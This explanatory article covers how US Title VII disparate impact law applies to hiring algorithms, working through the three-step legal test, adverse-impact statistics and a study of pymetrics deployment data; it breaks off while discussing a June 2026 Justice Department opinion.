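# What an adverse-impact finding shows about whether a less discriminatory hiring algorithm exists

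## What does Title VII ask about a hiring algorithm, and in what order?

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main US federal law against job discrimination, bars employers from discriminating by race, color, religion, sex or national origin, including when they use software to make decisions. A hiring algorithm is software that scores, ranks or screens job applicants. When it advances one group's applicants less often than another's, auditors and regulators call the measured gap adverse impact. Such a gap can lead to a legal inquiry under Title VII. One of the later questions in that inquiry is whether the employer could have used another method that served its needs as well with a smaller gap. Lawyers call that method a less discriminatory alternative, and it may itself be an algorithm.

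A finding of adverse impact shows less than it may seem to about whether a less discriminatory algorithm exists, in large part because of the order of the legal questions.

### How the software works and who is involved

The vendor pymetrics, which screens applicants through online games, is unusually well documented. For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) obtained its records from December 2018 to December 2022, which cover about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers.

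Someone who applies to one of these employers uses the pymetrics platform to play 12 or 16 games meant to measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed and planning. The software turns the play into numerical features and reuses them if the same person applies for another pymetrics-screened job within 330 days. For each client, pymetrics trains a classifier, a model that sorts people into two classes. It uses at least 50 current employees in the role as positive examples and random profiles from its database as negative examples. In effect, the model learns to tell the client's chosen employees from people in general, and the client shapes it mainly by choosing those employees.

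The model then gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1 and recommends those who score above 0.5, though some clients prefer finer tiers. On average, the models recommend 58.2% of a position's applicants. The employer still decides whom to interview and hire, but a position draws 2,404 applications on average, so a recruiter is unlikely to look at applicants the model did not recommend.

*How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (Sharma and Molamohammadi, 2026) describes the parties involved in a hiring algorithm, each of whom sees only part of it. Applicants can complain and contest decisions, but they have no access to the scoring method. The vendor designs the algorithm but often cannot see how it performs once an employer uses it. The employer chooses the vendor and the settings but cannot inspect the model. Outside auditors usually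 have limited access to the software and its training data. Regulators can enforce the law but struggle with the technical detail.

The federal regulator for Title VII is the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC). Under the statute, reproduced in the EEOC's *Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964*, the "complaining party" may be the EEOC, the Attorney General or a private person entitled to sue. The "respondent" is usually an employer. The definition of employer covers firms with fifteen or more employees and "any agent" of such a firm, which may bring vendors within the law.

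Courts are still working out how far Title VII applies to hiring software. Derek Mobley, a Black applicant over 40, sued Workday, which supplies recruitment software to many employers, after he applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform and got none. He applied for one at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected less than an hour later. In July 2024 a federal court in California held that he had plausibly alleged that Workday acted as its customers' agent, according to the law firm Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers’ Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024). The ruling let the case go forward without deciding whether the software was unlawful.

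### Treatment and impact

Mobley's case also illustrates the most basic distinction in this area of law. He brought two kinds of claim, and only one survived.

Disparate treatment is the claim that an employer intentionally treated someone differently because of race, sex or another protected trait. Disparate impact is the claim that a practice that appears neutral falls more heavily on one group, and that the employer cannot justify it or could have avoided the harm. The EEOC (2000) explained in a letter to a member of the public that an employer can be liable for a neutral practice even if it never meant to discriminate.

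The court dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination because he had not alleged specific facts suggesting that Workday meant its tools to discriminate, though it left him room to revive them if evidence of intent emerged. It allowed his disparate impact claims to continue. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, reports that his Title VII race claim was still proceeding on that theory in June 2026, when the court ruled on a further motion. Most disputes about hiring algorithms are likely to rest on disparate impact too, since a vendor that trains a model on game scores or résumés rarely leaves evidence that it meant to exclude anyone.

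The EEOC (2025) used "adverse impact" and "disparate impact" interchangeably in its now-archived guidance on hiring algorithms. Using "adverse impact" for the statistic and "disparate impact" for the legal claim is safer, because the claim can fail even when the statistical gap is large.

### Griggs v. Duke Power

The disparate impact claim comes from the Supreme Court's 1971 decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, whose text appears in Open Casebook's *Disparate Impact*. Duke Power had 95 employees at its generating plant in Draper, North Carolina, 14 of them Black. Until Title VII took effect in July 1965, the company openly kept its Black workers in the Labor Department, where the best-paid job paid less than the worst-paid job in the four other operating departments.

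After the company dropped that policy, other barriers remained. It had required a high school diploma for most departments since 1955, and in 1965 it extended the rule to workers who wanted to move out of Labor. On the day the Act took effect, it began to require new employees outside Labor to pass two aptitude tests. A few months later, it let existing workers without a diploma transfer if they passed two tests, one of general intelligence and one of mechanical comprehension. The passing scores were near the national median for high school graduates. White workers met these requirements far more often than Black workers, whom the state had long sent to inferior segregated schools.

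The lower courts found no discriminatory purpose behind the requirements, and the Court of Appeals ruled for the company on that ground. The Supreme Court did not dispute that finding, and noted that the company paid two-thirds of the tuition for workers who went back to finish high school. But it held that good intent does not make a requirement lawful if it works as "built-in headwinds" against a minority group and is unrelated to ability to do the job. The employer had to show a "manifest relationship" between the requirement and the work.

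Duke Power could not show that its requirements were related to job performance. A vice president testified that the company had adopted them because it judged that they would improve the workforce, without any real study of whether they predicted performance. White employees hired before the diploma rule continued to do the jobs well and win promotions.

Two features of the decision matter for algorithms. First, the Court did not condemn the requirements merely because Black workers met them less often. It said explicitly that Congress had not guaranteed anyone a job regardless of qualifications. Second, the company lost because it could not justify its requirements, and nobody had to identify a better test.

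### The three steps

Congress codified the modern form of the inquiry in 1991 at 42 U.S.C. § 2000e-2(k). Even the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion that would greatly lighten the employer's burden, sets out the same steps in the same order.

**Step one: a particular practice causes a disparity.** The complaining party must prove this, and a lopsided workforce is not enough. Joe's Stone Crab, a Miami Beach restaurant, hired 108 male food servers and no women between 1986 and 1990. A federal appeals court in 2000 nevertheless threw out a disparate impact judgment against it, because no neutral practice accounted for the gap. (The court sent the case back for another look at intentional discrimination, which was where the facts seemed to point.)

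If an employer's process has several parts, Title VII requires the complaining party to show that each challenged part causes a disparity, unless the parts cannot be separated for analysis. That exception could matter for hiring software, since a résumé parser, a ranking model and a cutoff may come from different companies. In Mobley's case, the court accepted Workday's algorithmic tools as a specific enough practice to let the suit proceed, although the tools varied from customer to customer.

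At **step two**, the employer must prove that the practice is job related and consistent with business necessity. The burden of proof has two parts. The burden of production requires a party to put evidence before the court. The burden of persuasion also requires it to convince the judge or jury, so it loses if the evidence is evenly balanced.

In 1989 the U.S. Supreme Court decided *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio*, a suit by nonwhite workers who held mostly unskilled, lower-paid jobs at Alaskan salmon canneries. The Court held that the employer need only produce evidence of a business justification, while the burden of persuasion stayed with the workers. Under *Wards Cove*, if an employer offers a middling study of its hiring test and the expert evidence is evenly balanced, the employer wins that point.

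The Civil Rights Act of 1991 reversed the *Wards Cove* rule that left the burden of persuasion on the plaintiff. The amended statute requires the employer to "demonstrate" that the practice is job related, and it defines that word to include the burdens of both production and persuasion. If the evidence on job relatedness is evenly balanced, the plaintiff now wins that issue. Congress kept the *Wards Cove* requirement that plaintiffs tie the disparity to a specific practice.

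The practice must also be job related "for the position in question." *Griggs* had already required that a test measure the person for the job, and a model that identifies good employees in general would not obviously meet that standard. An employer cannot defend intentional discrimination, or disparate treatment, by showing business necessity.

**At step three, the burden returns to the complaining party**, who must show that another practice would serve the employer equally well with less disparity, and that the employer refuses to adopt it. This is hard for an applicant challenging an algorithm, who will rarely have the data or computing power to build a rival model. Even an applicant who proves that a better algorithm exists must still show the employer's refusal.

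The steps fit together like this:

```
Adverse-impact finding
    |
    v
STEP ONE: Does a particular practice cause a disparity?
    Complaining party must prove it.
    Not proved --> claim fails
    Proved     --> step two

STEP TWO: Is the practice job related and consistent
          with business necessity?
    Employer must prove it.
    Not proved --> employer liable
    Proved     --> step three

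STEP THREE: Is there an equally effective practice with less
            disparity, which the employer refuses to adopt?
    Complaining party must prove it.
    Not proved --> claim fails
    Proved     --> employer liable
    ^
    |
Evidence about other algorithms
```

A court considers the adverse-impact finding first, the employer's justification second, and the less discriminatory alternative third. An employer can lose at the second step, as Duke Power did, even if no better method exists, or at the third step even if its algorithm is well justified.

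### Two mistakes

An adverse-impact finding does not by itself prove that the employer broke the law. The pymetrics study, for example, has a solid finding. Bommasani and colleagues analyzed each position separately and found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.62% of them. But they did not examine whether the games predict job performance, which is the main question at step two, so most of the analysis needed to decide whether any of those employers violated Title VII remains to be done. The EEOC's archived guidance also covered the disparity and expressly left aside whether a tool validly measures job-related traits.

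An adverse-impact finding also does not prove that a better algorithm was available and the vendor failed to use it. In the pymetrics case, the vendor said that it tried to remove disparities from every model it built. Outside researchers, in a study that pymetrics funded, inspected seven of the models and found that the company had constrained them during training to avoid adverse impact. Disparities still appeared in deployment. The finding would be the same whether the vendor searched badly and missed a better model, searched well and had little room left to improve, or tested its models on people who differed from the actual applicants.

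Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) argue in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* that when an algorithm shows a disparate impact, an equally accurate and less discriminatory one almost always exists, though developers are unlikely to find it unless they look. Their reason is model multiplicity, the fact that many models can be equally accurate overall while treating individuals and groups differently. They may be right about most models, but in their argument an adverse-impact finding establishes only that there is a gap to shrink. The case for an alternative depends on what other models can do, and an auditor who has measured only the deployed algorithm has no evidence about that.

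## What does an adverse-impact finding measure?

An auditor who has measured only the deployed algorithm knows, for any two groups, how many people in each group applied and how many of them the algorithm advanced. Every adverse-impact figure is calculated from those four counts.

### The calculation

A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants whom the procedure advances. Its impact ratio is that rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. If group A has the highest rate, then

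$$s_A = \frac{x_A}{n_A}, \qquad s_B = \frac{x_B}{n_B}, \qquad r_B = \frac{s_B}{s_A}$$

where $n$ is the number of applicants in a group and $x$ is the number who advance.

Suppose a hiring algorithm advances 480 of 1,200 applicants in group A and 240 of 800 in group B. The selection rates are 40% and 30%, so B's impact ratio is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75.

The four-fifths rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies issued in 1978. Under the rule, the agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact and a higher ratio as no such evidence. The EEOC's *Select Issues* (2023), its guidance on hiring software, called this "merely a rule of thumb." (The guidelines may not last: the Justice Department declared them unlawful in June 2026, according to the federal personnel agency, OPM (2026), and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw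 Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC has sent a proposal to rescind them to the White House.)

The ratio measures the size of the gap and ignores how much data lies behind it. Auditors therefore add a significance test, which asks how often a gap this large would turn up if the two groups really had the same selection rate. A common choice is the two-sample z-test. It first pools the groups to estimate one shared rate:

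$$\hat{p} = \frac{x_A + x_B}{n_A + n_B} = \frac{480 + 240}{1200 + 800} = 0.36$$

It then divides the observed gap by the typical size of a gap that chance alone would produce:

$$z = \frac{s_A - s_B}{\sqrt{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})\left(\frac{1}{n_A} + \frac{1}{n_B}\right)}} = \frac{0.10}{0.0219} \approx 4.6$$

If only chance separated the groups, z would fall outside −1.96 to 1.96 about 5% of the time, which is the conventional cutoff. A value as extreme as 4.6 would occur about five times in a million. Bommasani and colleagues count adverse impact only when the ratio is below 0.8 and z is at least 1.96. The example meets both conditions.

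"Chance" here refers to who happened to apply, since the pymetrics models are deterministic and always give the same score to the same game play. In effect, the test treats the 2,000 applicants as a sample from a larger pool of people who might have applied, and is used to judge whether the gap would probably persist in that pool.

The test also compares the two rates with each other, not their ratio with 0.8. In the example, a standard 95% confidence interval for the impact ratio runs from about 0.66 to 0.85. The data leave little doubt that the algorithm advances group B less often, but they are compatible with a true ratio slightly above four-fifths. So an auditor who reports a "statistically significant violation of the four-fifths rule" usually claims more than the two calculations support.

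### Smaller and larger pools

Because z depends on the number of applicants and the ratio does not, the two measures can disagree in either direction.

| Applicant pool | Group A advances | Group B advances | Impact ratio | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 480 of 1,200 (40%) | 240 of 800 (30%) | 0.75 | 4.6 |
| One-twentieth the size, same rates | 24 of 60 (40%) | 12 of 40 (30%) | 0.75 | 1.0 |
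| Ten times the size, narrower gap | 4,800 of 12,000 (40%) | 2,880 of 8,000 (36%) | 0.90 | 5.7 |

In the small pool, the ratio fails the four-fifths rule, but chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 31% of the time. With these rates and this mix of groups, the employer would need roughly 370 applicants for the gap to be statistically significant. In the large pool, the ratio passes comfortably, but the gap is almost certainly not due to chance.

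*Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* (Raghavan and Kim, 2024) gives a starker example of the small-sample problem. Two firms, one with 100 applicants of each sex and the other with 10, each hire 30% of the men and 20% of the women, for a ratio of 0.67. If the smaller firm had hired one more woman and one fewer man, the four-fifths rule would have found adverse impact against men. Raghavan and Kim rightly say that the disparity is clearly more meaningful at the larger firm, though even there z is only about 1.6.

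The guidelines address both problems. Under their text, reprinted in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022), a smaller difference can still amount to adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant. Where the numbers are too small to be reliable, the guidelines allow evidence from a longer period or from similar use of the same procedure elsewhere. Evidence from elsewhere could be useful with hiring algorithms, since one vendor may run the same model for several employers.

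Unlike the ratio, a significance test depends on sample size. Raghavan and Kim point out that with enough data, a test will detect small, idiosyncratic differences that may not deserve legal action, while with too little data it can miss a practice that does discriminate. They report that courts consider both the size of the gap and its statistical significance, and apply no fixed formula.

### What the auditor decides before dividing

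The formulas are simple, but somebody has to choose the counts that go into them, and reasonable choices can give very different answers.

The first choice is often the cutoff score, which the employer or vendor sets before the auditor arrives. Most hiring algorithms produce a score, and the selection rate depends on the cutoff. Suppose that scores in both groups of the running example follow bell curves with the same spread, and that B's curve is about a quarter of a standard deviation lower. A cutoff that advances 40% of A then advances 30% of B, a ratio of 0.75. If the employer advances only 10% of A, it advances 6% of B, and the ratio drops to 0.60. If it advances 80% of A, it advances about 72% of B, and the ratio rises to 0.89. The model and the applicants are the same in all three cases, but the algorithm fails the four-fifths rule at the first two cutoffs and passes at the third.

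Selective employers are more likely to fail the four-fifths rule. Raghavan and Kim compare a process that hires 2% of white applicants and 1.5% of Black applicants with one that hires 90% and 73%. The first fails because the ratio of the Black hiring rate to the white rate is 0.75, though the rates differ by half a percentage point. The second passes with a ratio of 0.81, though the rates differ by 17 points and it rejects Black applicants 2.7 times as often as white ones. Raghavan and Kim doubt that the more selective process is the greater threat to equal opportunity.

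An employer can also choose a cutoff that roughly equalizes the selection rates while the scores still favor one group. If recruiters then work down the ranked list, the gap reappears at the interview stage, where nobody may be measuring it.

Another choice is who counts as an applicant. Say the employer in the running example advertises more widely, and 200 more people from group B apply, of whom 30 advance. Nobody is worse off, but B's selection rate falls to 27% and its impact ratio to about 0.68. The guidelines note that special recruiting can distort the comparison in this way. They also note the reverse case, in which an employer has discouraged members of a group from applying and the selection rates look better than they should.

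Some hiring software has no applicants to use in calculating selection rates. Raghavan and Kim describe a tool that searches a platform's profiles and recommends the ten best matches to a recruiter. The denominator could be everyone on the platform, people in the same industry, or people with suitable qualifications, and each choice can give a different impact ratio.

The comparison group can also be a problem, because the four-fifths rule compares each group with whichever group has the highest rate, and that group may be tiny. If the running example also included a group C with ten applicants, six of whom advanced, C would become the benchmark at 60%. Group A's ratio would then be 0.67, and the rule would flag A as well, though z for that comparison would be only about 1.3.

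The impact ratio also depends on which stage of hiring it covers. Suppose human interviewers see the 720 people whom the algorithm advanced, and hire 48 from group A and 32 from group B. That is 4% of each group's original applicants, so the final impact ratio is 1.0 even though the algorithm's own ratio is 0.75. Since a Title VII claim targets a particular practice, the algorithm's gap can still matter when the final hiring rates are equal, and the final ratio alone would not show it.

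Finally, the auditor has to decide whether to analyze each job separately or pool them. Here is one way the running example could arise at an employer with two jobs:

| | Group A | Group B | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 360 of 720 (50%) | 80 of 160 (50%) | 1.00 |
| Job 2 | 120 of 480 (25%) | 160 of 640 (25%) | 1.00 |
| Both jobs together | 480 of 1,200 (40%) | 240 of 800 (30%) | 0.75 |

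The algorithm treats the two groups identically in each job, so the pooled gap exists only because members of B mostly applied for the job that is harder to get. Pooling can also hide a gap. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of a tool that could produce equal selection rates overall by recommending only men as doctors and only women as nurses.

### The pymetrics data, pooled and by position

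Deployment records from the vendor pymetrics show how much pooling matters. Bommasani and colleagues calculated selection rates with and without pooling for the vendor's 1,746 positions.

Pooled across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of applications from White applicants, 56.8% from Hispanic applicants, 53.3% from Asian applicants and 52.5% from Black applicants. The rate for Black applicants is 0.90 times the rate for White applicants, so the gap is small enough to pass the four-fifths rule, consistent with an earlier analysis published by pymetrics researchers. The gap is still statistically significant. The study's figures imply about 155,000 applications from Black applicants and 640,000 from White applicants, which gives a z of around 40.

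The researchers then repeated the calculation for each position that had at least 30 applicants with self-reported race. The federal standard is meant to identify discrimination by a single employer, and they argue that pooled figures from a vendor serving many employers are at best an incomplete way to apply it. (Official guidance for New York City's hiring-audit law, they note, appears to merge such data.) The results look quite different:

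| Group | Pooled selection rate | Positions analyzed | Adverse impact, uncorrected | Adverse impact, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 82 (10.6%) |
| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 47 (5.3%) |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 6 (0.8%) |
| White | 58.3% | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 4 (0.5%) |

The researchers corrected for multiple testing because, even if no model treated any group differently, z would still reach 1.96 against a fixed comparison group in about one position in forty, or roughly 19 of the 772. They used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which ranks the p-values (the probabilities of seeing so large a gap by chance) from smallest to largest. With $m$ tests, it compares the $k$-th smallest p-value with $0.05 \times k/m$, finds the largest $k$ whose p-value is within its limit, and keeps that result and every one with a smaller p-value. On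 average, no more than about 5% of the results it keeps should be false alarms.

Chance could account for most of the apparent adverse impact against Hispanic applicants, which falls from 46 positions to 6, but not for the results for Black and Asian applicants. The running example would still be significant under the procedure even as one of 772 tests, because its p-value is about 0.000005 and the strictest limit would be 0.05/772, or about 0.00006.

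An auditor who scans hundreds of positions and reports the worst ones needs to correct for multiple testing, but an applicant who sues over one job may have only one test to run. The researchers use the corrected figures as their main result, but say the uncorrected ones may be equally relevant to enforcement, because the EEOC can choose to investigate only the employers whose positions show adverse impact.

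The affected positions received 39,986 applications from Black applicants, 25.87% of all applications from that group. If these applications had been recommended at the same rate as those from the most selected group, another 11,513 would have received a recommendation. The equivalent figure for Asian applicants is 29,320. Adverse impact by sex alone was rare, occurring against women in 17 positions and against men in one. But when race and sex were combined, 43.84% of applications from Black women went to positions with adverse impact against Black women.

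The study's main weakness is missing data. Only 40.2% of applicants reported their race, and 3.6% of all applicants identified themselves as Black. Much of the gap comes from employers, who decide whether pymetrics may ask about race. Under the federal guidelines in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Information on impact* (2024), employers should keep records that disclose the impact of their selection procedures, but an outside researcher gets only the data the vendor holds.

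The researchers expect their figures to understate adverse impact, because they had to exclude positions with too few self-reports and could not count applicants who gave no answer. They probably do understate the number of affected positions. Small positions included in the analysis also had little chance of showing a statistically significant gap. With 30 Black applicants, 300 White applicants and a White selection rate of 58%, the Black selection rate would have to fall to about 0.68 of the White rate for the gap to be significant (z = 1.96).

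The direction of error in any one position is harder to guess, because people who report their race may differ from those who don't. In the running example, if 120 of the 240 group B applicants who advanced report their group, but only 180 of the 560 who did not advance do, B's measured rate is 120 of 300, or 40%, and the measured gap disappears. This pattern is less likely at pymetrics, which collected demographic data on an exit screen, presumably before applicants learned the result. Still, candidates who do well might be more willing to answer for other reasons.

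The study also covers one vendor with an unusual, game-based product, and many of its applicants were outside the United States. About 16% reported living in the US, over half gave no country, and the most common city was London. The researchers apply a US standard throughout, so some of the positions they flag may fall outside Title VII. They had no independent measure of how well the rejected applicants would have done in the job.

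### Criticism of the four-fifths rule

Scholars and advocates criticized the four-fifths rule as soon as it appeared. A later analysis in personnel research, *The Four-Fifths Rule for Assessing Adverse Impact* (2004), describes the rule as intuitively appealing and easy to calculate but identifies many ambiguities in how the guidelines define it and how people use it.

Recent critics focus more on software developers who mistake the rule for the law. In *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, a later version of the 2022 paper, Watkins and Chen (2024) object that the field of responsible AI treats one part of disparate impact law as the whole. The documentation for Fairlearn, a toolkit for measuring fairness, also warns of a "very common misuse" connected with the rule (*Common fairness metrics*). *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) still calls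 the rule the "dominant legal test for adverse impact in the United States."

According to Raghavan and Kim, courts have generally refused to treat the four-fifths rule as decisive, and a selection-rate ratio below 0.8 is neither necessary nor sufficient for a finding of disparate impact. Some courts have found low ratios inadequate where few people were involved. In 2023, the EEOC suggested that employers ask vendors whether they had relied on the four-fifths rule or on a standard such as statistical significance, which courts often use.

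Raghavan and Kim worry most about developers who build models to pass the adverse-impact test. As they describe the usual practice, a vendor trains a model, checks the selection rates, removes the data attributes that contribute to any significant gap, retrains and repeats until the model passes. The procedure looks the same whether the vendor wants a fair model or wants to deny a future plaintiff the statistics needed to start a case.

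A passing result also depends on the test data. A model that passes on applicants in New York City may fail in Atlanta, or in New York a few years later, because the mix of applicants will differ. A vendor can also improve its result without changing how the model treats real applicants, either by adding well-qualified members of the disadvantaged group to the test data or by using a smaller dataset so that fewer gaps are statistically significant.

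Raghavan and Kim still want to keep comparisons of selection rates, for good reasons. The comparison doesn't require information about how well people would have done the job, which is often unavailable, so biased performance data can't distort it. If a company's past managers underrated Black employees, a model trained on those ratings can look accurate for everyone while reproducing the managers' bias. The accuracy figures will not reveal that bias, but the selection rates might. The comparison works reasonably well as a first check on whether a practice deserves a closer look.

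### What the counts leave out

The four counts do not show who was qualified. An algorithm that ignored every application and advanced a random 36% of each group would have an expected impact ratio of 1.0 but no predictive ability. In the running example, 320 people in group B would have advanced at A's rate, 80 more than the 240 who did. The data do not show whether any of those 80 would have done the job well, or whether they were better candidates than the people who advanced.

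Part of the difficulty is timing. Once an employer is using the algorithm, it sees how the people it hires perform and never learns how the others would have done. The vendor is better placed during development, because its training data include outcomes for everyone in them. Raghavan and Kim therefore want audits before deployment to report three further measures:

- Predictive validity, which is how closely the model's predictions match actual outcomes.
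- Differential validity, which is whether the predictions are more accurate for one group than for another.
- Subgroup calibration, which is whether people with the same score have similar outcomes whatever their group.

These measures depend on the quality of the outcome data, and on whether the people in the training data resemble the eventual applicants.

The counts also don't show what the tool was supposed to predict. The vendor might have trained it to predict sales, performance reviews or how long an employee stays, or to pick out people who resemble chosen employees, as pymetrics did. Any of these targets could yield 480 of 1,200 and 240 of 800, but the disparity would need a different explanation in each case. For instance, a model that predicts tenure may reflect who has historically had reasons to leave, while one that looks for people who resemble current staff may reproduce earlier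 hiring.

The counts also contain no information about other models. Bommasani and colleagues say they cannot determine whether a less discriminatory algorithm was available to pymetrics, because they could not see how the company developed its models or what alternatives it could have produced at similar cost.

A passing ratio also doesn't show that no less discriminatory algorithm exists. Suppose the tool in the running example had advanced 34% of group B, for a ratio of 0.85. An equally accurate model with a ratio of 0.97 might still exist, and the vendor might have found it in an afternoon. Raghavan and Kim hope that the prospect of a statistical test will push firms to look for such models. But a vendor that only wants to reach 0.8 has no reason to keep looking once its model does.

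## Why does a disparity not establish that the law was broken?

In the running example, the hiring algorithm advances 40% of group A and 30% of group B, and chance is very unlikely to explain the gap. A court would still need to know which part of the hiring process produced the gap and whether the employer has a good enough reason for using that part. Since June 2026, the Justice Department has answered both questions much more favorably to employers than the Supreme Court did in *Griggs*, so the law is unusually unsettled.

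### Finding the practice that caused the gap

The causation rule goes back to *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988). Clara Watson, a Black bank employee, applied for four promotions, and supervisors relying on their own judgment gave all four to white colleagues. The Supreme Court allowed disparate impact claims against such subjective decisions. But four justices would have required the plaintiff to isolate the specific practice that caused the disparity, because a workforce can be unbalanced for many innocent reasons. A majority adopted that rule a year later in *Wards Cove*.

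The cannery workers in *Wards Cove* showed that white people held most of the better jobs while nonwhite people held most of the cannery jobs. A federal appeals court thought this was enough to make the employer justify its practices. The Supreme Court disagreed, because the employer might not be to blame if few nonwhite workers were qualified for the better jobs. The justices also worried that if workers could sue over numbers alone, employers would protect themselves with racial quotas. In 2015, when the Court extended disparate impact to housing in *Inclusive Communities*, it again called for a "robust causality requirement."

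Causation is usually easier to show for a hiring algorithm than it was for the cannery workers. Selection rates start from the people who actually applied, and the software's recommendations are normally on record. The difficulty is more often that the software has several parts. Suppose a résumé parser, which turns documents into data, cannot read 30 résumés from group A and 100 from group B, so the ranking model never sees them:

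| Component | Group A | Group B | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parser reads the résumé | 1,170 of 1,200 (97.5%) | 700 of 800 (87.5%) | 0.90 |
| Model advances the applicant | 480 of 1,170 (41.0%) | 240 of 700 (34.3%) | 0.84 |
| Both together | 480 of 1,200 (40%) | 240 of 800 (30%) | 0.75 |

The component ratios multiply to give the overall ratio, which is why each component passes the four-fifths rule while the whole process fails it. Both component gaps are statistically significant, and a plaintiff could challenge either. The employer would then have to justify two different practices. It would struggle to defend a parser that loses résumés, but it might have a good case for the model. If nobody can separate the components, the statute lets a court treat the whole process as one practice.

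Some causes outside the hiring process affect who applies, and an employer is generally not answerable for those. Others affect who passes. In *Griggs*, fewer Black workers had diplomas or passed the tests largely because the state had sent them to inferior segregated schools, and the Court still held Duke Power responsible for the job requirements that excluded them. So an employer has to justify selecting for a quality even if group B's applicants have less of it for historical reasons.

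### What validation shows

An employer can lawfully use a test that one group passes less often, if the test is job related and nobody proves that an equally good alternative was available. The usual evidence of job relatedness is a validation study. The Uniform Guidelines recognize three kinds:

- **Criterion-related validity:** data show that scores predict or correlate with important parts of job performance.
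- **Content validity:** the test samples the work itself, as a typing test does for a typist.
- **Construct validity:** the test measures a trait, and evidence shows that the trait matters for success in the job.

In the cleanest criterion-related study, an employer scores its applicants, hires people without looking at the scores, and rates their work a year later. The researcher then calculates the correlation $r$ between score and rating, which runs from −1 to 1, and tests whether it could be due to chance:

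$$t = r\sqrt{\frac{n-2}{1-r^2}}$$

An employer with a small workforce may fail to validate a test that really does predict performance, because the guidelines generally call for significance at the 5% level. A correlation of 0.20 is statistically significant with 200 people (t is about 2.9) but not with 50 (t is about 1.4).

Few employers will hire without looking at the scores, so many studies test current employees instead. These people have already survived a selection process, and their scores are often bunched together, which weakens the correlation. If applicants' scores are $U$ times as spread out as employees' scores, a standard correction is

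$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{rU}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2U^2}}$$

A correlation of 0.20 among employees becomes about 0.38 after correction if applicants' scores are twice as spread out as employees' scores. The correction assumes that the relationship seen among employees also holds for people the employer never hired, which may be wrong.

None of this is quite what happens when a vendor trains a model to recognize people who resemble current employees. The vendor pymetrics, for example, trains each model on employees whom the client selects and on random profiles from its own database. If training gives the two sets equal weight, then the best possible score for someone with features $x$ is

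$$\text{score}(x) = \frac{f_E(x)}{f_E(x) + f_R(x)}$$

where $f_E(x)$ is how common those features are among the chosen employees and $f_R(x)$ is how common they are among the random profiles. Job performance does not appear in the formula. It can affect the score only indirectly, through whom the employer hired, who stayed, and whom the client chose as examples.

Suppose that 60% of a client's chosen salespeople have fast processing speed, compared with 30% of random profiles. A fast applicant then scores 0.60 / 0.90, or 0.67, while a slower one scores 0.40 / 1.10, or 0.36. With a cutoff of 0.5, the model recommends every fast applicant and no slow ones. If 40% of group A's applicants and 30% of group B's are fast, the model recommends 480 applicants from group A and 240 from group B, as in the running example.

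This model separates the client's employees from strangers with 65% accuracy. Now suppose that the fast and slower salespeople sell equally well. The accuracy figure would be unchanged, but the employer would have no evidence that processing speed matters in the job. If the fast ones sold 20% more, the employer would have the beginnings of a defense. The four counts are the same in both cases. (Equal sales would not prove that speed is irrelevant either, since the slower people who sold badly may have left.)

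A client can help by choosing only its best performers, but the model would still be comparing them with strangers, who may differ in many ways unrelated to the job. Comparing strong and weak performers in the same job would be more informative. Alternatively, the vendor could try to show construct validity, with evidence that its games measure traits such as risk-taking and that those traits matter for the position.

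The guidelines do not let employers substitute a vendor's promotional material or a test's reputation for this evidence. An employer may rely on a study done elsewhere, but only if the people in the study did substantially the same work.

### The presumption in the Uniform Guidelines

Under 29 CFR 1607.3(A), the federal agencies consider a selection procedure with adverse impact discriminatory unless the employer has validated it or satisfied another section, which covers alternative procedures and cases where validation is not feasible. A low ratio alone therefore does not break the rule, and an employer with a ratio of 0.75 and a sound validation study can comply. An employer with no adverse impact generally has no duty under the guidelines to validate anything, even if its tool is useless.

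The disparity triggers the duty to produce evidence, and the presumption arises when that evidence is missing. This roughly matches step two under Title VII, where the employer loses if it cannot prove job relatedness. An auditor who has found an impact ratio of 0.75 but has not asked whether the algorithm was validated has established only one of the two things the presumption requires.

The presumption in the guidelines also does not bind courts. It is the agencies' interpretation of the statute, which a court may or may not find persuasive. The EEOC's *Statement of Regulatory and Deregulatory Priorities* (2026) explains that, under Title VII, the agency can issue binding regulations only on procedure, recordkeeping and reporting.

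### The Justice Department's opinion of June 2026

On June 9, 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on legal questions, told EEOC Chair Andrea Lucas that her agency's interpretation of disparate impact was unconstitutional. It argued that the government may not discriminate by race or press others to do so. Because almost every hiring practice affects some group more than another, it said, employers who fear liability for disparities will start making decisions by race to reduce them. It concluded that courts should avoid this conflict with the Constitution by reading Title VII narrowly and using disparate impact only to "smoke out" practices that carry a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination.

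The phrase comes from Justice Scalia's concurrence in *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a 2009 case about a fire department that discarded the results of a promotion exam. The Office of Legal Counsel also relies on *Louisiana v. Callais*, a 2026 case in which the Supreme Court restricted liability under part of the Voting Rights Act to circumstances that strongly suggest intentional discrimination.

Two of its principles would change steps one and two. (A third concerns proof of an alternative practice.)

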